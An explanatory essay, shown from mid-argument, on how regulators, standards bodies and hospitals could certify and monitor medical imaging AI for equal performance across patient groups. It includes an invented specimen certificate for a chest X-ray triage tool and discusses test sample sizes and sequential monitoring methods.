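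The rule fits a risk calculator that uses race as an input better than an imaging model. A chest X-ray model may receive only pixels, so it is unclear whether a hospital would have to identify it under this duty, even though networks can recognise race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the rule does not specify a fairness criterion or a margin, and a hospital could make "reasonable efforts" without auditing enough patients to detect a gap.

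### How often makers and researchers report group results

Outsiders can check some of this evidence in the FDA's published summaries. Almarie and colleagues found that 73 of the 168 summaries from 2024 (43.5%) gave the sex of the test patients and 26 (15.5%) gave their race or ethnicity. Only 49 gave both sensitivity and specificity, even for the whole test population.

An earlier review found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6% of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, so reporting seems to have improved. That figure is an average over almost three decades, so we can't tell from it when the improvement began. Listing patients' race is a much lower standard than reporting results for each race. A summary could state that 12% of the test patients were Black without giving the number of their cancers that the model missed. However, the FDA may have seen group results that it did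 not publish.

The evidence for dementia products has similar gaps. HMP Global Learning Network describes a study of 24 FDA-authorised AI devices for Alzheimer's disease and related conditions, 20 of which measure the volume of brain structures. The researchers found limited information about the demographics of the patients the evidence came from.

Walston and colleagues reviewed published studies of commercial radiology products and found only 77 that reported results by patient group. Another 315 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race but did not break down the product's results in the same way. A new analysis of existing data may therefore supply much of the missing evidence, if the groups are large enough.

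Test datasets are often too small to compare a detector's performance between men and women. Walston and colleagues illustrated this with 21 datasets that researchers had used to test commercial tuberculosis detectors, 14 of which were probably too small. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex, a study needs roughly 139 men and 139 women with tuberculosis. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One study with that prevalence had only 1,232 patients in total.

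Even this standard is more lenient than the equivalence test from the fourth section, because estimating each sex's sensitivity to within 5 points does not prove that the gap between them is under 5 points. Proving that at a sensitivity of 90% would take about 617 tuberculosis patients of each sex. If the disease was equally common in men and women, only two of the 21 datasets had that many. Sex is also the easiest comparison, since each group makes up about half of the population.

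Studies funded by the manufacturer were about as likely as others to include group reporting, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a substantial difference. More than half of the products (135 of 252) had only one study each, while one chest X-ray product had 34.

Walston and colleagues describe a circular problem, in which regulators lack the data to write rules on bias and companies produce little data because no rules require it. They also note that current rules don't require companies to publish the evidence behind an approval.

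Japan has the same problem. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 products that Japan's regulator had approved, and none gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results for different makes of scanner. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, with between 1.3 and 2.0 false positives per patient depending on the make. Companies can evidently publish separate results, though the make of a scanner is easier to record than a patient's ethnicity.

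Evidence on the care that patients eventually receive is even rarer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three were evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Most of the studies were observational, with limited analysis by group. FDA clearance is therefore weak evidence that a fair model leads to fair care.

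### The European Union

In the EU, most imaging models need approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally requires this for software that informs diagnosis. The notified body examines the maker's technical documents and quality management system, then issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. With the certificate, the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. The notified body audits the maker at least once a year and can withdraw the certificate.

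This is a certificate in the sense of the first section, but the regulation behind it has no separate test for equal performance between patient groups. It requires the maker to have clinical evidence that the device performs as intended in its target population, and to keep collecting evidence after sale. Walston and colleagues likewise note that FDA approval or a CE mark means that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but does not establish that it is unbiased for particular groups.

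The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. It treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for the specific groups hospitals will use it on.

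The Act also strengthens the notified body's role. Medical devices would still go through one assessment under the device rules, which would also cover the AI Act's requirements. The notified body could ask for access to the training and test data. If it was not satisfied with the maker's tests, it would have to carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. If the training data failed to meet the requirements, the maker would have to retrain the model before applying again. These powers come closer to an independent fairness audit than any others described here.

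A notified body still needs a standard for judging the results, and the Act sets no numerical margin for differences between groups. Even with the right to run its own tests, it would face the same shortage of patients as everyone else. These duties also do not apply to medical devices yet. The Act as adopted set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

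The Commission also proposed a larger change in December 2025, as part of a revision of the device regulations. The change would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add AI requirements through the device rules.

Supporters of this approach want to spare device makers two overlapping sets of rules, which is reasonable because notified bodies already have long queues. But the duty to examine data for bias would depend on what the Commission later wrote into device law. For an equity certificate, what that rule required would matter more than which law contained it.

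### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's device rules still follow the older EU directives that the 2017 regulation replaced. They allow makers to put some medical software in the lowest risk class and declare that it complies, with no outside assessment required. Higher-risk products need an assessment by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark.

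The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move much of the software in the lowest risk class into higher classes. An independent review of equity in medical devices recommended this in 2024 for all but the simplest AI devices. Since June 2025, makers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring their products after sale. Neither change limits how much a device's performance may differ between patient groups, although both would create more opportunities to find such differences.

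The MHRA is still working out more specific rules for AI. Through its AI Airlock programme, it works with companies on products that are hard to assess under existing rules. In September 2025, it launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

Another MHRA plan would speed up market access for some devices already authorised by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA. This could get useful products to patients sooner without a repeat review, but it would also carry over the first review's omissions. Lunde observes that FDA clearance often helps companies sell a product around the world, including in poorer countries where nobody has tested it on local patients. A model that the FDA cleared on US data could have different gaps between patient groups in Britain, for the reasons in the sixth section.

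### Technical standards

Laws often leave the details to technical standards. In the EU, a maker that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. A European standard on bias could therefore define "sufficiently representative" more precisely.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards for the AI Act, including one on managing bias. The work has taken longer than planned, and the European Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Because these standards must cover AI in many industries, they are unlikely to specify how large a sensitivity gap is acceptable in breast screening.

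The international bodies ISO and IEC have published a technical report that describes ways to measure bias in AI systems, including several of the criteria in the third section. A later specification covers how to reduce bias in models that classify or predict. Both can help an auditor work consistently, but neither sets a pass mark for clinical use.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Certification bodies can audit a company against it, checking, for instance, that someone is responsible for assessing risks and that the company reviews its own performance. A company could meet the standard and still sell a model with a large fairness gap, as long as it had a sound process for deciding what to do about such gaps.

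Medical device makers also follow ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk, and the FDA recommends a companion document on applying it to AI. The maker lists possible harms, estimates their likelihood and severity, and reduces the risks it considers unacceptable. A higher rate of missed cancer in one group can be assessed as one of these harms. But the maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with the same gap between groups could reach different conclusions. A reviewer can more easily check whether each company followed its criteria than whether those criteria were fair.

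The British standard BS 30440, published in 2023, is closer to what a hospital needs because it is specifically for healthcare AI products. Auditors can check its criteria for clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into care and fairness at each stage from development to monitoring. Because the standard applies to many types of product, it relies on suitable evidence for each one rather than a single margin for all. A supplier's compliance could give a hospital confidence that someone had looked for differences between groups, but the hospital would still need to see the results to know how large those differences were.

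### Private assurance and hospital certification

In the US, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health organisations and technology companies, has promoted independent testing. Developers or hospitals can ask its assurance providers for an outside evaluation of a model. CHAI also publishes a template for a model card, a short summary of a product's purpose, data, performance and known limitations.

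A model card's reliability depends on whoever fills it in, whereas an assurance provider can run the model on data from patients the developer has never seen and calculate sensitivity for each group. Most official schemes lack this kind of measurement. Walston and colleagues also suggest that a network of outside laboratories could help hospitals and companies evaluate products in different settings.

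Independent testing still has the same statistical problems. A provider whose test data include only 60 cancers from a small ethnic group can't prove that a gap is under 5 points. The client and provider also have to agree on the criterion and the margin. If the client can choose them after seeing the results, or can decide not to publish a bad result, the test offers much weaker assurance.

In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, also published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It covers governance, privacy, data security, staff training, reporting safety problems, monitoring, and assessing risk and bias. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for health organisations on 1 June 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health, a network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health network to earn it.

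This certification applies to the organisation and does not validate individual AI products. A certified hospital should have a process for choosing products, checking them for bias and responding to problems. Such a process is valuable because a gap can appear after a change of scanner, patients or threshold, and the hospital is often best placed to notice, as the maker may never receive the data that would reveal it.

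A hospital can follow a good process and still miss unfairness. In the fifth section's example, a model caught 56% of disease in group B, but flawed diagnoses made its sensitivity look like 80%. A hospital could audit that model every month, record the results carefully and find nothing wrong each time. Two certified hospitals could also use the same product and accept different performance gaps between groups. A certificate at either hospital is therefore not evidence that its mammography model works equally well for all women.

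The table sorts the schemes by the evidence that reviewers mainly examine.

| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence | Performance by patient group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA 510(k) clearance | A product | Documents, including the maker's test results | Recommended in draft guidance; no margin |
| Section 1557 rule | A hospital's use of decision tools | Organisational process | No specific test |
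| EU device certificate | A product and its maker's quality system | Documents and organisational process | No separate fairness test |
| EU AI Act as adopted, once its duties apply | A product and its maker's data practices | Documents and organisational process | Maker reports it where appropriate; notified body may run tests; no margin |
| UK device rules | A product | Maker's declaration in the lowest class; documents and process in higher classes | No separate fairness test |
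| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Organisational process | Not measured |
| BS 30440 | A healthcare AI product | Documents and organisational process | Supplier provides evidence; no common margin |
| CHAI model card | A product | Document | Developer reports it |
| CHAI assurance providers | A product | Measured performance | Provider can measure it; no common margin |
| Joint Commission certification | A health organisation | Organisational process | Individual products not validated |

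## What would a fairness certificate have to contain?

None of today's main schemes limits how much an imaging model's performance may differ between patient groups. A certificate that set such a limit might look like the example below. It covers an invented product called CollapseFlag, which checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and moves suspicious images up the reading queue.

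### A specimen certificate

| Clause | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Version | CollapseFlag 2.4, with its numerical settings and a decision threshold of 0.31 |
| Use | Reordering the queue for frontal chest X-rays of adults; a radiologist still reads every image |
| Criterion | Equal sensitivity, with limits on false positives; a panel of radiologists, emergency doctors, statisticians and patients chose this before the test and published its reasons |
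| Groups | Women and men; ages 18–44, 45–64 and 65 or over; White, Black and Hispanic patients |
| Minimum performance | Sensitivity of at least 85% and FPR of at most 10% in every group |
| Margin | Gaps below 5 points in sensitivity and 3 points in FPR between groups of the same kind |
| Test data | One X-ray each from 2,360 patients with an untreated collapsed lung and 20,000 without one, at 14 hospitals that had no part in developing the model |
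| Reference standard | The majority view of three radiologists who have not seen the model's output, or a same-day CT scan where one exists |
| Result | All limits met; a model that broke any of them would pass at most 5% of the time |
| Site conditions | Listed X-ray machines and image software; portable X-rays at most 25 points more common in one group than in another; a passed local test |
| Expiry | Two years after issue, or on any change to the model, threshold or listed equipment |

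These are the sensitivities behind the result. Each lower limit has a 95% chance of being below the true sensitivity.

| Group | With a collapsed lung | Flagged | Sensitivity | Lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 940 | 855 | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Men | 1,420 | 1,305 | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Age 18–44 | 760 | 700 | 92.1% | 90.3% |
| Age 45–64 | 850 | 780 | 91.8% | 90.1% |
| Age 65 or over | 750 | 680 | 90.7% | 88.8% |
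| White | 1,300 | 1,196 | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Black | 600 | 546 | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Hispanic | 400 | 364 | 91.0% | 88.4% |
| Asian (not certified) | 60 | 54 | 90.0% | 81.8% |

All certified groups are above the minimum, and every gap between them is within the margin. The largest gap consistent with the data is between the youngest and oldest adults, with a 90% interval of −0.9 to 3.8 points.

The certificate leaves out Asian patients because the test data included only 60 of them. The interval would have been too wide to pass even if the model did equally well for Asian and White patients, so the assessor excluded the group before running the model. A fair model would have an 80% chance of passing the comparison with White patients if the test data included about 310 Asian patients who had a collapsed lung.

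Products reach the market after much smaller tests. In July 2026, the FDA cleared CXRDetectAI, a triage tool that looks for collapsed lungs and fluid around the lung. Its maker tested it on 839 X-rays, and it flagged 97.4% of the 190 that showed a collapsed lung. About 6% of the test patients were over 85, so if collapsed lungs were equally common at all ages, only about 12 cases came from that group. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, lists a similar tool whose test included 139 collapsed lungs.

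Certification takes fewer patients when sensitivity is high. At a sensitivity of 97%, showing that a gap between groups is within 5 points takes roughly 200 ill patients per group, compared with 874 at 85%. If half of CXRDetectAI's 190 cases were women, its test had about half the cases needed to compare the sexes.

### What each clause leaves open

The specimen certificate names the model's version and threshold so that hospitals don't rely on a test of different software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, describes a UK breast screening programme in which a product recalled 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold. Adjusting the threshold locally cut this to 13.0%. The rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines'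 software. The specimen therefore lists the imaging equipment and its software as well as the model. It still depends on hospitals noticing and reporting such upgrades.

The panel deals with the conflict between fairness criteria by choosing a criterion. If the model misses a collapsed lung, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, which is a good reason to put sensitivity first. False alarms push other patients back, so the false positive rate has limits too. There is no limit for positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, so the certificate should print it for different prevalences. With a sensitivity of 91% and a false positive rate of 6% in every group, a flag is correct 24% of the time in a group where 2% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 13% of the time where 1% do. No test can establish that the panel chose well, and another panel could reasonably choose differently.

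The list of groups shows the limits of the evidence. The specimen certificate covers women and Black patients separately, but it does not cover Black women as a group.

The clauses on test data and the reference standard reduce the problem of unreliable diagnoses. Three readings limit the effect of one radiologist's mistakes, and a CT scan can reveal a collapse that is hard to see on an X-ray. The certificate still depends on the assumption that the remaining mistakes are no more common in one group than in another. Testing only on untreated patients prevents a model from scoring well by detecting the chest drains often used in treatment instead of the collapse.

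The site conditions limit the effect of differences between hospitals. Suppose the test found a sensitivity of 93% on fixed machines and 89% on portable ones in every group, and portable X-rays were equally common in all groups. At a hospital where portable X-rays are 25 points more common in one group, the gap grows by 25% of 4 points, or 1 point. Added to the 3.8 points above, that makes 4.8, which is still below 5. This calculation covers only the type of machine, so a hospital could meet every condition and still have one group whose collapses are smaller and harder to see.

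An expiry date limits how long a change can go unnoticed. The two-year period is a judgement, and a certifier could shorten it if monitoring showed faster changes.

### Who would hold the data and run the test?

The most expensive requirement is a bank of test images that makers never see. If one patient in a hundred had an untreated collapsed lung on their X-ray, finding 2,360 cases would require searching the records of about 236,000 patients. Few hospitals could do this alone, and those that pool their data also need to record patient groups in the same way. Oberije and colleagues, for example, used ethnicity records from only one of their three centres, where staff collect them routinely.

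The images don't have to leave the hospitals. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, an NHS feasibility study, two commercial chest X-ray products processed images at each site, and the hospitals shared only anonymous, aggregated results. A test bank could work the same way, but the assessor would still need to check that every hospital applied the same reference standard.

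The assessor also needs to run the model. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* recommends that vendors give hospitals trial access, but notes that some vendors instead ask for the hospital's data and return the results. An assessor would have to insist on access, because sending the images to the vendor would reveal the test.

Makers could also learn the test through repeated attempts. If the assessor reported every group's sensitivity after each failure, a maker could adjust the model until it happened to suit those images. Reporting only "fail" reveals much less. The assessor can then divide the 5% chance of a false pass among a fixed number of attempts, such as five at 1% each. Testing at 1% instead of 5% requires about 52% more patients for the same power. The bank should keep separate images for showing failed makers what went wrong,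 and it should replace the secret ones regularly.

If makers could choose and pay their own assessors, a strict assessor would lose business. The bank could assign assessors instead and pay them from a common fund. Someone must also have the power to suspend or withdraw a certificate without the maker's consent, and a public register should show hospitals each certificate's current status.

Liability should depend on why a certificate was wrong. A 5% error rate means some unfair models will pass by chance, even if everyone does their job properly. Making the assessor pay for all such errors would lead it to charge a great deal or refuse to certify, but never making it pay would give it less reason to be careful. A sensible division would make the assessor liable for negligent testing, the maker for concealing information, and the hospital for using the product outside its stated conditions.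 Regulatory clearance doesn't settle who is liable. In its letter clearing CXRDetectAI, the FDA notes that its device centre does not evaluate information about contract liability warranties.

### Testing and monitoring at the hospital

Before staff see any flags, the hospital should run the model silently on its own patients. Most hospitals have too few collapsed lungs to repeat the sensitivity test, but they can check the false positive rate. For example, if CollapseFlag wrongly flagged 120 of 1,000 healthy women, the 95% interval would run from 10.1% to 14.2%. The whole interval is above the 10% limit, so the model would fail. The radiotherapy guidance suggests that a hospital without the resources for local tests could work with others that have similar equipment.

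After that, the hospital needs to keep checking without raising frequent false alarms. If it ran an ordinary test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 46%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that stay valid however often the auditor looks at the data. The researchers developed them for audits of generative AI, but the same calculation works for sensitivity.

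The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that sensitivity has dropped below the minimum, $q$. In the simplest version, each new patient with the disease multiplies the money by

$$\frac{p(Y;\,q-\delta)}{p(Y;\,q)},$$

where $Y$ records whether the model flagged the patient, $\delta$ is the size of drop the auditor wants to detect, and $p(Y;\gamma)$ is the probability of that result if sensitivity is $\gamma$. With a minimum of 85% and a drop of 10 points, a flagged patient multiplies the money by 0.75/0.85, or 0.88, and a missed patient by 0.25/0.15, or 1.67. If the true sensitivity is at least 85%, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore raise an alarm at 20 and keep the false alarm rate at 5% forever.

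If sensitivity is 75% from the start, the alarm comes after roughly 100 patients with the disease. Detection takes longer if the model performs well at first. After 100 patients with the disease at a sensitivity of 91%, the money has typically fallen to about a thousandth of a unit, and detecting a drop to 75% then takes roughly 300 more patients.

A method called CUSUM avoids this by resetting the money to 1 whenever it falls below that. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so the auditor limits how often they happen. If the alarm is set to go off when the money reaches 1,000, false alarms come at least 1,000 ill patients apart on average while sensitivity is 85%. A drop to 75% takes a little under 200 patients to detect. Roy and colleagues applied CUSUM to the equalised-odds gap between groups, but they call their work an "initial probe" rather than a validated clinical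 tool.

A hospital that sees 30 collapsed lungs a year in one patient group would need about six years to detect such a drop, so hospitals would have to pool their monitoring results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the general trade-off between avoiding false alarms, detecting changes quickly, limiting the number of diagnoses staff must check, and dividing patients into finer groups.

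Monitoring also depends on reliable diagnoses. A radiologist reads every X-ray that CollapseFlag processes, so most diagnoses arrive quickly, whereas a missed cancer may take years to appear. But a radiologist who sees a flag may examine the X-ray more carefully, and collapses that both the model and the radiologist miss will be recorded as correct negative results. Blind second readings of a random sample of unflagged X-rays would reveal some of these missed collapses. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) discusses a cheaper method: a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and staff inspect cases where these disagree with the imaging model. It warns that the extracted diagnoses can also be wrong.

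Monitoring can detect some warning signs without confirmed diagnoses. FAMOS looked for changes in the incoming images, in the products' outputs and in how often the AI and humans agreed. Such changes don't establish that a fairness gap has grown, but they are a reason to investigate, and the certificate could specify that response.

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Change in the images, flag rate or agreement with radiologists | The hospital investigates |
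| New threshold, scanner or imaging software | The certificate stops applying at that site until the model passes a new local test |
| Sensitivity alarm at one hospital | Blind rereading of recent X-rays; suspension there if the drop is real |
| Sensitivity alarm in the pooled results | The assessor suspends the certificate everywhere and repeats the main test |
| Evidence that the maker saw the test images or hid a known gap | Withdrawal |

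Suspending a triage tool usually does limited harm, because staff go back to reading X-rays in the usual order. If the suspended product replaces a human reader, the hospital would suddenly need more staff, so the product's certificate should require a backup plan.

### When the maker updates the model

The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a product. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan might let the maker sell CollapseFlag 2.5, but the fairness certificate would still cover only version 2.4.

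If every update cancelled the certificate, makers might postpone useful repairs, but a certificate that covered every version the plan allowed would leave hospitals relying on the maker's own tests. A reasonable compromise would base the amount of retesting on the type of change. After a security patch, the assessor could confirm that the model gives every image in the bank the same score as before, then add the new version to the certificate. A retrained model or a new threshold would have to pass the full test again before hospitals could use it as a certified product. The retest could be quick because the images would already have diagnoses, but it would use up one of the maker's attempts.

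The assessor should compare each new version with both the previous version and the fixed minimum levels, so that small losses can't build up. A change control plan covers only the maker's changes, so a software upgrade on a hospital's X-ray machine would still require a new local test.

### Proposals for regulators, developers and hospitals

*Introducing a Fairness Checkpoint for Data Quality and Evidence During Regulatory Review* (Shabani and Rahimzadeh, 2025) proposes three ways for a regulator to check fairness. The first is a checkpoint that a product must pass before its review can continue. Every product would meet the same minimum standard, but regulators would first need to agree on criteria, and makers would need time to design trials around them. The second is a fast-track system that would give products with the best fairness scores a quicker review. This creates no new barrier,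 but some products would have no fairness assessment, and makers might use measures that can't be compared. The third is a label, adapted from a proposal by the legal scholar Sara Gerke, that lists facts about a product's data and tests. It would help only if users could interpret those facts.

If the specimen certificate were compulsory, it would work like the airport check. A voluntary one could qualify a product for faster review. Shabani and Rahimzadeh focus on whether the data represent the patients, and they want every product tested in both well-resourced and poorly resourced settings. Representative data do not ensure equal results, so a certificate also needs limits on errors.

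Safety engineers have long used assurance cases, which set out a goal, the claims that would have to be true to meet it, and the evidence for each claim. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, extend the method to fairness. One of their examples is a draft case, with six claims, for a research tool that measures scar tissue in heart scans. The claim that anyone can get the software is easy to support, because its code and licence are public. The main support for the claim that the tool does not discriminate between patient groups is that 42% of the input data came from women. The team had not validated the tool's accuracy for other protected groups, partly because suitable data are expensive and hard to share.

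Burr and colleagues describe the case as incomplete, and its layout makes the missing evidence easy to see. A similar argument could accompany the CollapseFlag certificate to explain why the panel chose its criterion and why the site conditions should be enough. The certificate would still need its numerical limits, because a clear argument can rely on weak evidence.

Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL) is a framework that gives hospitals 37 procedures for assessing an existing product and 34 for a new one. Clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and a community representative helped develop it. In their 2023 preprint, Kim, Hasan and colleagues assign 13 of the 37 procedures for existing products to the stage at which a hospital defines the product's scope and use, before it designs the workflow. The hospital identifies existing inequities, sets a goal for reducing them, chooses a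 fairness measure and records its reasons. It then tests the product on past and current patients, monitors it, and updates or stops using it if it misses the goal.

HEAAL covers both a model's errors and the care that follows its predictions. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* gives the example of a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. Double-booking those patients would have worsened inequities. According to the paper, each new site needs its own assessment, and hospitals can't apply the whole framework to every product without substantial support. So far, its developers have tested HEAAL on a model for sepsis in children that one hospital system built for itself. That test is weak evidence of how well the framework would work for imaging products that hospitals buy.

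### Cost, delay and the case for checking each image

The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank that advocates market-based health policy, opposes making third-party certification compulsory. Writing for the institute, Coleman (2026) argues in *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that certifiers would need data from many kinds of patients and machines, experts to label the data, and constant work to keep up with new products. Coleman says the price could be too high for rural hospitals and could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems. Coleman also objects that a certificate describes a product at one moment, and that a doctor can't tell from it whether the model will work for a particular patient.

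Most of the cost comes from collecting and labelling images, which a shared bank would require only once for each disease rather than once for each product or hospital. Monitoring and retesting can partly deal with changes over time, and Coleman accepts that certification could be combined with monitoring. The point about individuals is correct, because a group's sensitivity is only an average.

Coleman proposes a voluntary tool called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a hospital used an AI product on an image, the tool would compare that image with the ones the maker used to train and test the product. It would combine four scores:

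- similarity to the training images as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble the patient's
- similarity to the test images as a whole
- similarity to the closest single test image.

The test images would matter more, because they provide the evidence that the product works. If a patient's image was unusual, the doctor could choose not to use the product, ask for another check or rely less on its output. The maker would not have to publish its images. Selling the same software to many hospitals could keep the price low.

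The proposal could help with unusual scanners and anatomy, which group averages can hide. But it is still a hypothesis, and Coleman says researchers would need to find out how much dissimilarity should trigger a warning. It also can't establish that a model is fair, because an image may closely resemble thousands of training images that doctors misdiagnosed.

The warnings could even create a gap between groups. Suppose a model catches 90% of collapsed lungs in each of two groups, and doctors don't use it for patients who trigger a warning. If 2% of ill patients in one group and 10% in the other trigger warnings, the model catches 88% of collapsed lungs in the first group and 81% in the second. An auditor would have to include the warnings in the fairness test. The tool would then complement a certificate rather than replace it.

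Certification could also delay good products, as Shabani and Rahimzadeh acknowledge. If a useful triage tool arrives a year late, urgent patients in every group wait longer. One answer is to let the product go on sale under the ordinary rules and give the maker a deadline for certification. The HEAAL paper suggests paying more for products with rigorous evidence that they advance equity, which would reward makers for finishing early.

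Small companies are less able to pay for tests at 14 hospitals. A shared bank might help them by giving them access to the same test as their largest competitors, but only if it had public funding or charged fees that rose with sales.

### Small groups, false reassurance and levelling down

A certificate that leaves out small groups could leave the patients with the least evidence no better off. Coleman discusses a proposal by the bioethicists Robert Vandersluis and Julian Savulescu to use some AI products only for groups in which they perform well. But the lack of certification for a group should not automatically rule out using CollapseFlag for its patients. CollapseFlag detected 54 of 60 collapsed lungs in Asian patients, which is encouraging, and a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway. The certificate should include that result and its uncertainty, and renewal should depend on efforts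 to collect more cases. Otherwise, makers and hospitals could leave the same groups uncertified indefinitely.

A certificate should state on its first page which groups were left out and what assumptions remain, because some readers will treat any certificate as proof that a product is fair in every way. The HEAAL paper raises a similar concern about its own framework, warning that a hospital could choose favourable patients or results and use the framework as a "rubber stamp". It suggests that hospitals record their plans in a public register before they begin.

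An audit can add some protection by searching for badly served groups that nobody named in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such an audit can certify good performance in every group above a chosen size, provided the auditor would eventually find any failing group and has a large enough budget. They warn against broad claims when the auditor is weak.

A limit on gaps could also encourage levelling down, because the easiest way to pass might be to make the model less sensitive in the better-served group. The assessor could prevent this by running the maker's earlier versions on the same images and rejecting any version that became less sensitive in one group without a clinical reason. If the maker has seriously tried and failed to improve the model for the worse-served group, the assessor could certify the model on the minimum levels alone and print the gap on the certificate.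 Patients in that group would still benefit if the tool got their urgent X-rays read sooner than the ordinary queue would.
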